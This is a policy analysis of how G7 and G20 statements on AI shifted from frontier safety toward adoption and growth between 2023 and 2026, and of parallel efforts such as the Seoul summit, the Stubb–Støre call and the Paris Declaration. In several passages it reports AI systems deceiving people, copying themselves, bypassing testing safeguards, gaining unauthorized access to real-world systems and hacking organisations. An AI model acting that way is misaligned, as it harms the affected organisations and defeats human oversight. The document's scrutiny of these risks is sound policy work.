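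In their joint statement, the G20 (2026) ministers warned that "outdated or inflexible regulatory approaches can unintentionally restrict innovation". They described good AI as "secure and trustworthy", leaving out even "responsible", which had replaced "safe" at Kananaskis. They used "safety" once, in a sentence about using AI to compare test data on traded products. They didn't mention frontier models, weapons or cyberattacks, although three months earlier the G7 leaders had cited frontier models as a reason for their own officials to act.

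The G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) covers emerging technologies in general. Under the principles, governments aim to rely on existing rules for each industry and write new ones only where there is a gap. They should also consider "the opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption", meaning the benefits people miss when a technology is adopted late or not at all. The principles contain no similar advice about the cost of adopting a technology too early, though they do allow for "other factors".

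The agreed text is milder than some of the coverage suggests. The Star reports that the principles call on countries to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI, but the published version makes no such request. It allows new regulation of "novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address", and a regulator could reasonably argue that loss of control is one. It also leaves each country free to develop its own policies. The need for consensus limits the host too, since the Europeans could probably not have accepted a text that condemned their own AI law. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who led the meeting, called agreement in the G20 "no small feat" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026).

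At least one participant wanted more about danger. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, told Bloomberg after the meeting that AI was bringing new threats, including recent attacks by rogue AI models, and that governments should prepare for them together. She added, "It's not easy to agree among so many different countries", as The Star reports. The ministers' statement doesn't address the subject. Her comments are the closest thing to direct public evidence that a G7 participant wanted risk in a text and didn't get it. She didn't say who had objected, and since China and Russia were also at the meeting, the objection need not have come from the Americans.

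### What the American presidency of 2027 will show

The United States takes over the G7 presidency from France in January 2027. Kirton expects energy and technology, especially AI, to be among the central priorities of Trump's summit. During the last American G7 presidency, in 2020, the pandemic reduced the leaders' output to a short text with no commitments on AI, so that year is no guide to 2027.

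If frontier safety disappears from the 2027 texts, the reason will be no clearer than it is now, because the United States will be both the host and the member most likely to object. Observers won't be able to tell a veto from a lack of interest. The same would be true if the texts covered cyberattacks and weapons but left out unintended AI behaviour, as current American policy suggests they will.

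A text that included safety would be much more informative than one that left it out. If American officials name loss of control in their own chair's statement, or pursue the high-level group that France suggested in October, it will be hard to argue that Washington was the obstacle. Their treatment of the Hiroshima Reporting Framework will also matter. The framework imposes no rules, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft already take part, so an administration that disliked only regulation would have no reason to neglect it.

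Before then, Trump will ask the G20 leaders to adopt the Carolina Principles at his golf club in Doral, Florida, in December 2026. The United Kingdom chairs the G20 next and wants to raise international AI standards there in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The United States can block a joint text in the G20 as easily as in the G7. If it accepts AI safety language under a British chair but leaves it out of its own G7 summit, the host will have mattered more than the American veto.

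## Did worry about growth and competitiveness push safety aside?

The other G7 members had economic reasons to prefer texts about AI adoption, regardless of Washington's view of the word "safe". Their economies were growing slowly, American companies had built most of the leading models, and Chinese firms were competing harder in their export markets. According to the economic explanation, governments came to see AI mainly as a cure for weak growth, so they no longer welcomed language that might slow AI down. This explains most of what the G7 added to its texts after 2023, but it is a much weaker explanation for what the G7 removed.

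### Europe's fear of falling behind

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, set out the worry about competitiveness most fully in the European Commission's *The future of European competitiveness* (2024). At constant prices, he wrote, the gap between the EU's total output and that of the United States had grown from slightly more than 15 percent in 2002 to 30 percent in 2023. Adjusted for price differences between the two economies, the gap was 12 percent in total and 34 percent per person. Lower productivity explained about 70 percent of the per-person gap.

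Draghi put most of the blame on digital technology. Without the tech sector, European productivity would have grown about as fast as American productivity over the previous 20 years. He feared that AI would repeat the pattern:

- Developers in the United States had produced around 70 percent of foundation models since 2017.
- Three American companies held over 65 percent of the cloud computing market, in Europe as well as worldwide. The largest European operator had 2 percent of the EU market.
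- American AI start-ups attracted 61 percent of the world's funding, Chinese ones 17 percent and EU ones 6 percent.

He also worried about China as a rival in manufacturing. Chinese companies competed directly with euro-area exporters in almost 40 percent of sectors, up from 25 percent in 2002.

His remedy was partly to build more technology companies and partly to bring AI into industries where Europe was already strong, such as cars and medicines. *Competitiveness the European Way* (2026), from the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal foundation, makes the second point more bluntly, arguing that the economic gains come mainly from spreading AI through firms and much less from breakthroughs at the frontier. A government that believes this will want a G7 text about helping manufacturers and shops use AI, and will have little to say to frontier developers such as OpenAI.

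Draghi also criticised a frontier safety rule directly. He gave the AI Act's extra requirements for general-purpose models trained with more than a set amount of computing power as one example of over-cautious European law. The EU uses that threshold to identify the models most likely to be dangerous, so his criticism is the best evidence that worry about competitiveness could turn into opposition to safety rules.

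### How many firms use AI

Figures on uptake gave governments a simpler reason to act. In the OECD (2026) data, the share of firms using AI rose from 8.7 percent in 2023 to 20.2 percent in 2025. In 2025, 52 percent of large firms used it, compared with 17.4 percent of small ones. *SME AI adoption gap widens* (2026), from ICSB, an international small-business association, notes that small firms had more than doubled their use since 2023 but had still fallen 11 percentage points further behind. The relative gap narrowed, however, as those figures imply that a large firm was more than four times as likely as a small one to use AI in 2023 and about three times as likely in 2025.

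The G7 used national figures in its 2025 blueprint for small firms. The last column shows how many times higher uptake was among large firms than among small ones.

| Country | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Large firms compared with small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | – | 6.1% | 12.2% | 1.9 times |
| France | 5.9% | 9.9% | – | 3.9 times |
| Germany | 11.6% | 19.8% | – | 2.9 times |
| Italy | 5.1% | 8.2% | – | 4.7 times |
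| Japan | 16.9% | 18.4% | – | 2.0 times |
| United Kingdom | 9.9% | 16.1% | 20.5% | 1.9 times |
| United States | 4.9% | 6.2% | 9.3% | 1.7 times |

Survey methods differ too much to rank the countries, but nothing in the table suggests that American firms were using AI more than British or German ones. The fear of falling behind the United States must have come from the figures on productivity and model ownership. The uptake figures mostly supported a different worry, that small firms would miss out within each country. The table comes from the OECD's *AI adoption by small and medium-sized enterprises*, which Canada requested after it had already made small firms' use of AI a priority of its presidency.

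### Electricity for data centres

Energy became a G7 subject for AI in 2025 because data centres were growing faster than power grids could easily supply them. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency projects that data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 485 in 2025 and equal to about 3 percent of world demand. It expects consumption by centres built for AI, which grew by 50 percent in 2025, to triple by 2030.

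Even at three percent, the demand can be hard to manage because it is concentrated in a few places and arrives quickly. By 2027 a single rack of servers, the size of a large refrigerator, could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. Five technology companies now invest more than the world spends on producing oil and gas. Cost matters especially in Europe, where Draghi found that companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. The IEA thinks data centres need not raise prices, since steady demand can spread the cost of a grid over more users, but it warns that they could where supply is already tight.

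Not all of the G7's writing on energy was about growth. In May 2026, France wanted the digital ministers to recognise AI's environmental impact, which CP24 reports was a "key sticking point" with the United States. In the end, the ministers wrote only about energy consumption. Anne Le Henanff, the French digital minister, said the Americans had not even accepted at the start of the talks that the issue needed discussion.

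### The reasons the G7 gave

The G7 was open about its economic motives. In the 2025 blueprint, it compared AI to electricity and the steam engine and called wider adoption "to enhance productivity and prosperity" a key priority of its members. In May 2026, the digital ministers opened their Paris declaration by promising to "bolster productivity growth, strengthen national competitiveness, and improve quality of life" (G7). They also warned about AI-assisted weapons in that declaration.

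Members also spent money on these aims. The G7's account of how governments were carrying out the Kananaskis roadmap lists an EU plan to raise €200 billion in public and private investment, £2 billion for Britain's AI action plan, and $925.6 million in Canada, mostly for computing power. Because members were reporting on adoption, the list leaves out much of their safety spending, such as the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute.

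Japan's entry is more useful because it covers both innovation and safety. Of the ¥196.9 billion in its 2025 AI budget, ¥178 billion went to accelerating innovation. The remaining tenth covered both safe and secure AI and international cooperation. Yet Japan also did more than any other member to keep the Hiroshima process going. Its government evidently saw no contradiction between spending most of its AI budget on growth and defending the word "safe" abroad.

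### What the technology industry asked for

If governments dropped safety to please business, business would probably have asked them to. TECH7, a coalition of technology industry associations from the G7 countries and the EU, sends the G7 a list of requests each year. In *Enabling Trust, Innovation, and Prosperity in the Digital Age* (2025), written for the Canadian presidency, it asked for faster adoption, less regulatory burden, more computing power and help for small firms. The leaders' promises at Kananaskis were close to much of what TECH7 had requested.

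But the same associations also asked the G7 to promote the Code of Conduct, develop a way of certifying "high-impact advanced AI systems", and create "mechanisms for aligned oversight in frontier applications", including foundation models. The leaders took up neither certification nor oversight. TECH7's members had commercial reasons for asking, since a company that sells in seven countries would rather follow one set of rules than seven, and they wanted adherence to the Code to stay voluntary. Even so, the leaders could have written a paragraph on frontier oversight in 2025 with the industry's published support, so fear of upsetting companies is a poor explanation for its absence.

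A year later, the industry and the ministers moved in opposite directions. TECH7 (2026) wrote that "governance alone is not sufficient without large-scale deployment" and welcomed Canada's roadmap as a shift "from principles to implementation". It still wanted the G7 to build on the Hiroshima process, but to improve transparency and accountability and reduce bias. In its chapter on AI, it no longer asked for certification or frontier oversight.

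According to Bitkom, the German association in the coalition, TECH7 gave this text to the digital ministers on 28 May. The ministers issued their warning about weapons and cyberattacks the next day. The handover came too late to change a declaration that officials had negotiated for months. But the industry had been publicly calling for deployment, its main request, since 2025, and the ministers still included the warning.

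### Which AI rules Europe delayed

The EU's changes to its AI Act are the clearest case of a G7 participant loosening AI rules for economic reasons. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces them to Draghi's findings. The EU's national leaders asked for action on those findings in October 2024, and in November they called for a "simplification revolution". The European Commission proposed the changes a year later in its Digital Omnibus package, citing competitiveness and lighter regulatory burdens among its aims. When the Council approved the law on 29 June 2026, Marilena Raouna, the Cypriot minister speaking for the presidency, called it "another decisive step towards a more competitive European Union".

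The main change concerns "high-risk" systems, such as AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a place in education. The companies behind them were due to meet strict requirements from August 2026. They now have until December 2027 for stand-alone systems and until August 2028 for systems built into products such as medical devices. Legislators also weakened the duty on companies to make sure their staff understand AI.

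In the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators gave more practical reasons for the delay. Companies found it harder than expected to comply because the technical standards they needed were late, as were the national authorities that would check their compliance. These reasons are credible, since companies can't easily comply without the standards. Legislators also tightened parts of the Act by banning systems that make sexual images of real people without consent and giving companies less time to start marking AI-generated content.

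The National Law Review warned companies not to mistake the law for a broad pause on AI regulation. The EU kept its timetable for the duties on developers of general-purpose models, which is the important point for frontier safety. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce these duties, including additional ones for the most advanced models that may pose "systemic risks", according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

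So Europe gave a bank that scores loan applicants more time but gave developers of frontier models none, although the rules for those developers included the one Draghi had singled out. Economic self-interest may have helped to protect that rule, because most of the models it covers are American and it puts little burden on European companies. France has more to lose because it has its own developer, Mistral. A law is also harder to remove than a phrase in a communiqué, so the AI Act shows only that governments worried about competitiveness can accept frontier rules, and they might still not have fought for them in the G7.

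### The same worry in 2023 and 2026

The timing doesn't fit the economic explanation well. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, asked Draghi to write his report in September 2023 (European Commission, *The Draghi report on EU competitiveness*), the same month that the G7 ministers, with the EU taking part, were pressing for a code of conduct for AI developers. Europe's output gap with the United States had already reached 30 percent, and fewer than one firm in ten across the OECD was using AI. Draghi wrote in his foreword that Europe had been worrying about slow growth since the start of the century (European Commission). A worry that old can't by itself explain why the G7 wrote so much about dangerous models in October 2023 and so little in June 2025.

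A better version of the explanation is that governments had long worried about growth but only later settled on AI adoption as the answer. ChatGPT was less than a year old when the G7 wrote its Code, and few officials could have said how a small manufacturer would use such a system. By 2025 they had pilot projects, national plans and uptake statistics. This explanation fits the order of events reasonably well, but it can't rest on Draghi's report alone, because the G7's industry ministers had turned to productivity in March 2024, six months before he published it.

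Even this version does not fit 2026 well, because the worry about growth and competitiveness had not eased. Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, checked more than 560 of Draghi's recommendations almost two years after his report and found that the EU had carried out 30 percent. A study of euro-area firms, reported in Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026), found that only 7 percent described their use of AI as significant, although most had tried it. The G7 leaders cited the rapid progress of frontier models on 17 June, and the Council approved the delay to Europe's AI rules 12 days later, so governments were writing about dangerous models and loosening rules for growth in the same month.

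### Additions and removals

Worry about growth is enough to explain what the G7 added to its agenda. One would expect governments trying to raise productivity to propose help for small firms, AI in public services, exchanges of skilled workers and power for data centres, and the G7 said that raising productivity was its aim. American pressure, for example, would not have produced Canada's workshops for officials.

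Worry about growth and competitiveness is a weaker explanation for the removals. Keeping the word "safe" would not have burdened companies, and neither did Apulia's promise to bring the members' AI institutes closer together. Fear of China should even have increased support for some of the Code's advice. A government that wants to stay ahead of a rival has good reason to stop it from stealing model weights, yet the Kananaskis leaders didn't mention protecting them.

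Limited time and space may be part of the reason. The officials who prepared the G7's toolkit and blueprint for small firms worked in the same digital track that had produced the Code, so each new project may have left them less time for the Code. Canada had also chosen short statements. There is no public record of how officials divided their time, so this remains a guess. These limits would help explain why nobody received a new task on frontier risk in 2025, but they don't explain the missing warning, which could have fit in a sentence or two.

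## Did the safety work move to other forums?

The most charitable explanation for the G7's silence on dangerous AI models is that governments were dealing with them in other forums, and for 2024 it is a good one. From the Bletchley summit of November 2023 onwards, governments had a meeting devoted to frontier AI that included China and the main developers. A year later they also had a network of public institutes that could test models. The G7 has no laboratory and China isn't a member, so officials drafting a communiqué had little reason to repeat in two vague sentences what specialists were working out in detail elsewhere.

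### Where the work could have gone

| Forum | What governments used it for | G7 members taking part |
|---|---|---|
| AI summits: Bletchley (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025), New Delhi (2026) | Declarations by governments and promises by developers | All seven and the EU signed at Bletchley and Seoul; Britain and the United States refused in Paris |
| Network of AI safety institutes, from November 2024 | Shared methods for testing advanced models | Canada, France, Japan, the UK, the US and the EU as founders |
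| OECD | The Hiroshima Reporting Framework | All seven |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Legal duties on developers | France, Germany and Italy |
| United Nations | A scientific panel and a global dialogue | All seven |

The Seoul summit of May 2024 is the best evidence that safety work moved to other forums. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The G7's Code has no such limit. At the summit, ministers from 27 countries and the EU, including all seven G7 members, also recognised that an advanced model might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

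Three weeks later, the G7 leaders met in Apulia. They mentioned none of these dangers but promised to build on the Seoul summit and to have their AI institutes work more closely together. The institutes launched their network in San Francisco that November. The Italian texts look much less like neglect of these dangers when read alongside those from Seoul.

The EU's rules also support this explanation. In July 2025, less than a month after Kananaskis, the European Commission published a code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. It lists four severe risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess: loss of control, CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties behind it are law. A French or Italian official could reasonably have thought that another sentence in a G7 statement would add nothing, but Canadian,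 Japanese, British and American officials had no such law to rely on.

### The other forums turned at the same time

Most of the other forums also did less about safety in 2025, which suggests that the work did not move to them. For example, Britain called its meeting the AI Safety Summit, but France called its own the AI Action Summit, and India chose "AI Impact Summit" for its February 2026 meeting in New Delhi.

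The summits' programmes changed along with their names. At the Paris summit, France gathered countries into a coalition for sustainable AI. Norway's digital minister, Karianne Tung, said in the Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance's *Norway joins international coalition for sustainable AI* (2025) that she wanted to speed up the use of AI and that it needed a lot of energy. Both concerns came up again at the G7 summit in Kananaskis four months later. India organised its summit around people, planet and progress, and one of its seven working groups covered "safe and trusted AI".

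The institutes' network also dropped "safety" from its name. Its members founded it as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, but by May 2026 it was called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name is weaker evidence of a shift away from safety than it looks, because the institutes could do the same tests under either name, including tests of whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent.

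The G7's own wording is stronger evidence. Governments that hand a subject to another forum usually name that forum, as the leaders did in Apulia with their promises on the Seoul summit and the AI safety institutes. They renewed neither promise at Kananaskis.

Some observers at the time thought the G7 should lead rather than delegate. In *The G7 and the future of AI governance*, written for the Kananaskis summit, Chan and Alden (2025) warned against reading a deep split into the American and British refusals to sign the Paris summit declaration. They saw enough common ground on risk-based regulation, "trustworthy and responsible AI", and sharing information about incidents. The Kananaskis leaders used the words "trustworthy" and "responsible" but left out risk-based regulation and incident sharing, which would have required governments to act.

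### Progress at the United Nations

The UN did take on a larger role. In July 2026 it held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first international AI forum to bring all 193 member states together. One of its four themes was "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", a phrase the G7 leaders had dropped a year earlier.

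A new scientific panel of 40 members, chaired by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report there. The panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind. The chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

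Governments showed little demand for safety work during the preparations for Geneva. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Most kinds of contributor ranked safety first, according to Tanner and colleagues, but governments alone put "capacity-building" first, meaning help for countries to develop and use AI. The American representative spoke about adoption and economic growth. The dialogue is also mandated to hold only one more session, in May 2027, so it could hardly have taken over a permanent task from the G7.

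Two other gatherings that summer had little to do with frontier safety. At one, the United States and 34 other governments signed a statement on "AI opportunity" that favoured growth. At the other, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. Governments discussed AI in many forums in 2026, and in most of them they focused on its benefits.

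### Testing between governments and companies

Practical testing fared better than the declarations. In May 2026, America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. In June, President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The order rules out compulsory licensing and puts the Treasury and the security agencies in charge. Tanner and colleagues point out that it doesn't mention testing. The government may therefore use the 30 days to test models or only to identify which ones are powerful.

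Britain and Canada work together directly. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments promised in October to share information on the risks of frontier models and explore staff exchanges and joint evaluations. They had called their 2024 agreement the "Science of AI Safety Partnership" but renewed it as an "AI security partnership". Britain's AI institute had already replaced "safety" with "security" in its name, while Canada's still uses "safety".

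Britain and Canada plan to pass sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, their intelligence partnership with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. The other G7 members, France, Germany, Italy and Japan, don't belong to it. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), issued on 12 November, covers AI security, international governance, computing power and defence.

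The explanation is right in this limited sense, because testers need staff, equipment and access to secret models, and two or three agencies can arrange that far more easily than seven heads of government. But private cooperation does not replace a public text. A developer in Toronto or Tokyo can't learn what governments expect of it from a Five Eyes report, and most governments will never see the results.

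### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

In September 2026, two countries outside the G7 were the first to demand stronger action. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told the news agency NTB that his government would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. According to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), he was also phoning colleagues abroad. A week earlier, Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, had publicly warned about the speed of AI development.

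Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published their appeal on 21 September, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) gives the aim as keeping the most advanced models under humanity's control, and counts 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch. The text itself, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three requests:

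- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and enough access for independent evaluators.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in every region access to trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models cross capability thresholds.

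No G7 text since 2023 had included such a clear call for testing before release, and the Code had not made such tests mandatory. The leaders also began with a different danger from the one the G7 began with that year. They wrote that AI systems had recently bypassed testing safeguards and gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems", and did not mention terrorists or hostile states. They wanted AI to "remain under human direction, oversight and control".

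Three people on the launch list represent G7 participants: Mark Carney of Canada, Friedrich Merz of Germany and Ursula von der Leyen of the European Commission. Their signatures help identify who might have kept loss of control out of the agreed G7 texts. Germany and the EU are missing from the Paris Declaration, but their leaders had already signed an appeal for human control over frontier AI, so neither is a likely objector. That leaves the United States and Italy, though this inference is uncertain because a German official could accept the appeal and still dislike a particular phrase in a G7 draft.

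France, Japan and Britain weren't on the launch list, though this doesn't mean they opposed it. France was pressing the UN Security Council to discuss AI that same week, and the Council did so on 23 September.

### What the Paris Declaration commits its signatories to

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, President Macron brought together about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers in Paris and by video. The text they agreed, also called the Paris Call, contains three commitments and was the first that autumn to include promises from both governments and frontier developers.

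Governments, researchers and developers would build a common framework for evaluating models, drawing on existing frameworks and using shared standards and testing tools. It would cover misuse for cyberattacks and CBRN weapons, and also "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". Signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which might hold test methods and results. They also thought the institutes' network could help make results comparable between countries.

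The commitments gave everyone involved responsibilities according to their role. Signatories promised to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. Governments recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, and to build fail-safe mechanisms that can shut a model down, "including during training and internal use". The G7's Code has no equivalent of this shutdown promise. The promise matters for loss of control because a model could start misbehaving inside a company before any customer has used it.

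The signatories want companies and governments to share alerts about serious cyber incidents and "AI control incidents." Governments promised confidential channels through which whistleblowers could raise concerns without fear of reprisal.

The table puts both autumn texts through the same six checks as the G7's.

| Did the drafters... | September call | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| name CBRN or cyber misuse? | No: only break-ins by AI systems | Yes, both |
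| name loss of control or unintended behaviour? | Yes: systems evading safeguards | Yes, loss of control by name |
| ask for testing before release? | Yes, and mandatory | Partly: independent evaluation "across the model lifecycle" |
| ask for risk or incident reporting? | Yes | Yes |
| give a body a task on frontier risk? | No: a new institution is only an idea to explore | Barely: the institutes' network "can play" a role |
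| give more space to adoption, energy and growth than to risk? | No | No |

Both do better than any text the G7 agreed from 2024 to 2026, and the Paris Declaration goes further than the Code on loss of control.

The Paris Call's weaknesses are mostly in its qualifications. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing arrangements, so a company that already lets in testers of its choice may not have to change anything. On incidents, the signatories agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the same sentence in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits it, so somebody seems to have added or removed the word late. Neither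 version specifies who would do the verifying.

The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, and Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, also found it unclear how anyone would enforce the promises. Stanciuc notes that the declaration contains no shared limits on risk. In Seoul the companies had at least agreed to set their own limits. The Paris signatories cited those commitments as groundwork but did not turn them into a common limit.

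### Who signed in Paris

The declaration's first list of signatories named six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. By the next day the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs had added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Four of the seven G7 members had signed by then, but the United States, Germany and Italy had not. The declaration remains open to new signatures. France, Germany and Italy already have binding rules on frontier models through the EU, but of the three only France had signed.

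Ten companies signed at first, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Google or Meta. Germany's Black Forest Labs and Italy's Domyn signed even though their governments did not take part.

London Mercury listed nine AI firms at the leaders' session in Evian that June, and all of them except Google DeepMind signed in November. The signatories named "the G7 Evian AI meeting" and the Hiroshima process as part of the groundwork. So the Paris meeting was partly a second attempt at Evian, with more participants and no need for all seven governments to agree.

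### Wrong place, or no agreement?

There are good reasons to think the G7 is the wrong place for this work. Only governments can agree a G7 text, whereas in Paris the developers made promises directly, which allowed American companies to sign without their government. A wider forum can include countries such as Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, whose leaders joined the September call. Because the problem crosses every border, the work also seems to need China, which signed the Bletchley Declaration.

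But the new forums haven't brought China in. China signed neither autumn text at its launch, and *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the United States was holding its first bilateral dialogue on AI with China the same week as the September call. The governments that signed in Paris gave up US participation and gained mostly small countries without frontier developers. That choice makes more sense if they wanted a text that no single government could weaken than if they wanted broad participation.

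Canada's actions also suggest that the G7 was one of its preferred routes for safety work. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, gathered "like-minded ministers" to discuss AI safety on 18 September, and Carney signed the call three days later. On 22 September Solomon raised his proposed safety organisation with his G7 counterparts, which he would have had little reason to do if Canada considered the G7 the wrong place for it. France also tried to use the G7, putting loss of control into its chair's statement in October.

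The leaders organising the new effort blamed Washington. In interviews for *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026), they and their aides described the United States as reluctant to address the risks of a technology that is powering its economy. Støre said he heard the American president saying that only "beating China" mattered. Their account should be discounted somewhat, because they were promoting their own initiative and had reason to contrast it with an absent rival, and because President Trump had ordered the early-access scheme that June.

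At the closed lunch in Evian, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a different route, an alliance led by the United States to set rules for AI. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, reports that Canada supported the idea but nothing binding came of it. The proposal could have suited the G7, since every other member is an American ally. Five months later Anthropic signed the French text, and the United States had not launched a comparable alliance on loss of control.

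The foreign ministers' text of 10 November is the clearest evidence of a failure to agree, since the four G7 governments that had just signed the Paris Declaration accepted a joint text that does not mention loss of control. A planned division of labour could also explain the omission, with the G7 handling hostile states and other forums handling accidents. However, no government has announced such a plan, and France's October statement covered both hostile states and accidents.

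The timing is also evidence against a simple transfer. Attention to safety rose in both the G7 and other forums in late 2023, fell in both in 2025 and rose again in both in 2026. If work had been moving between them, attention would have risen in one as it fell in the other. Developments in the models themselves probably caused the 2026 revival in both. Nichols connects it to AI agents that had tried, sometimes successfully, to hack companies and governments, and the September call gives much the same reason.

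Moving the subject elsewhere also has a drawback. Most frontier developers are American, and the American government has testing agreements with five of them, but none of the new texts commits it to sharing what it learns about models that escape control. The other G7 members meet American officials several times a year and could ask for that information at G7 meetings.
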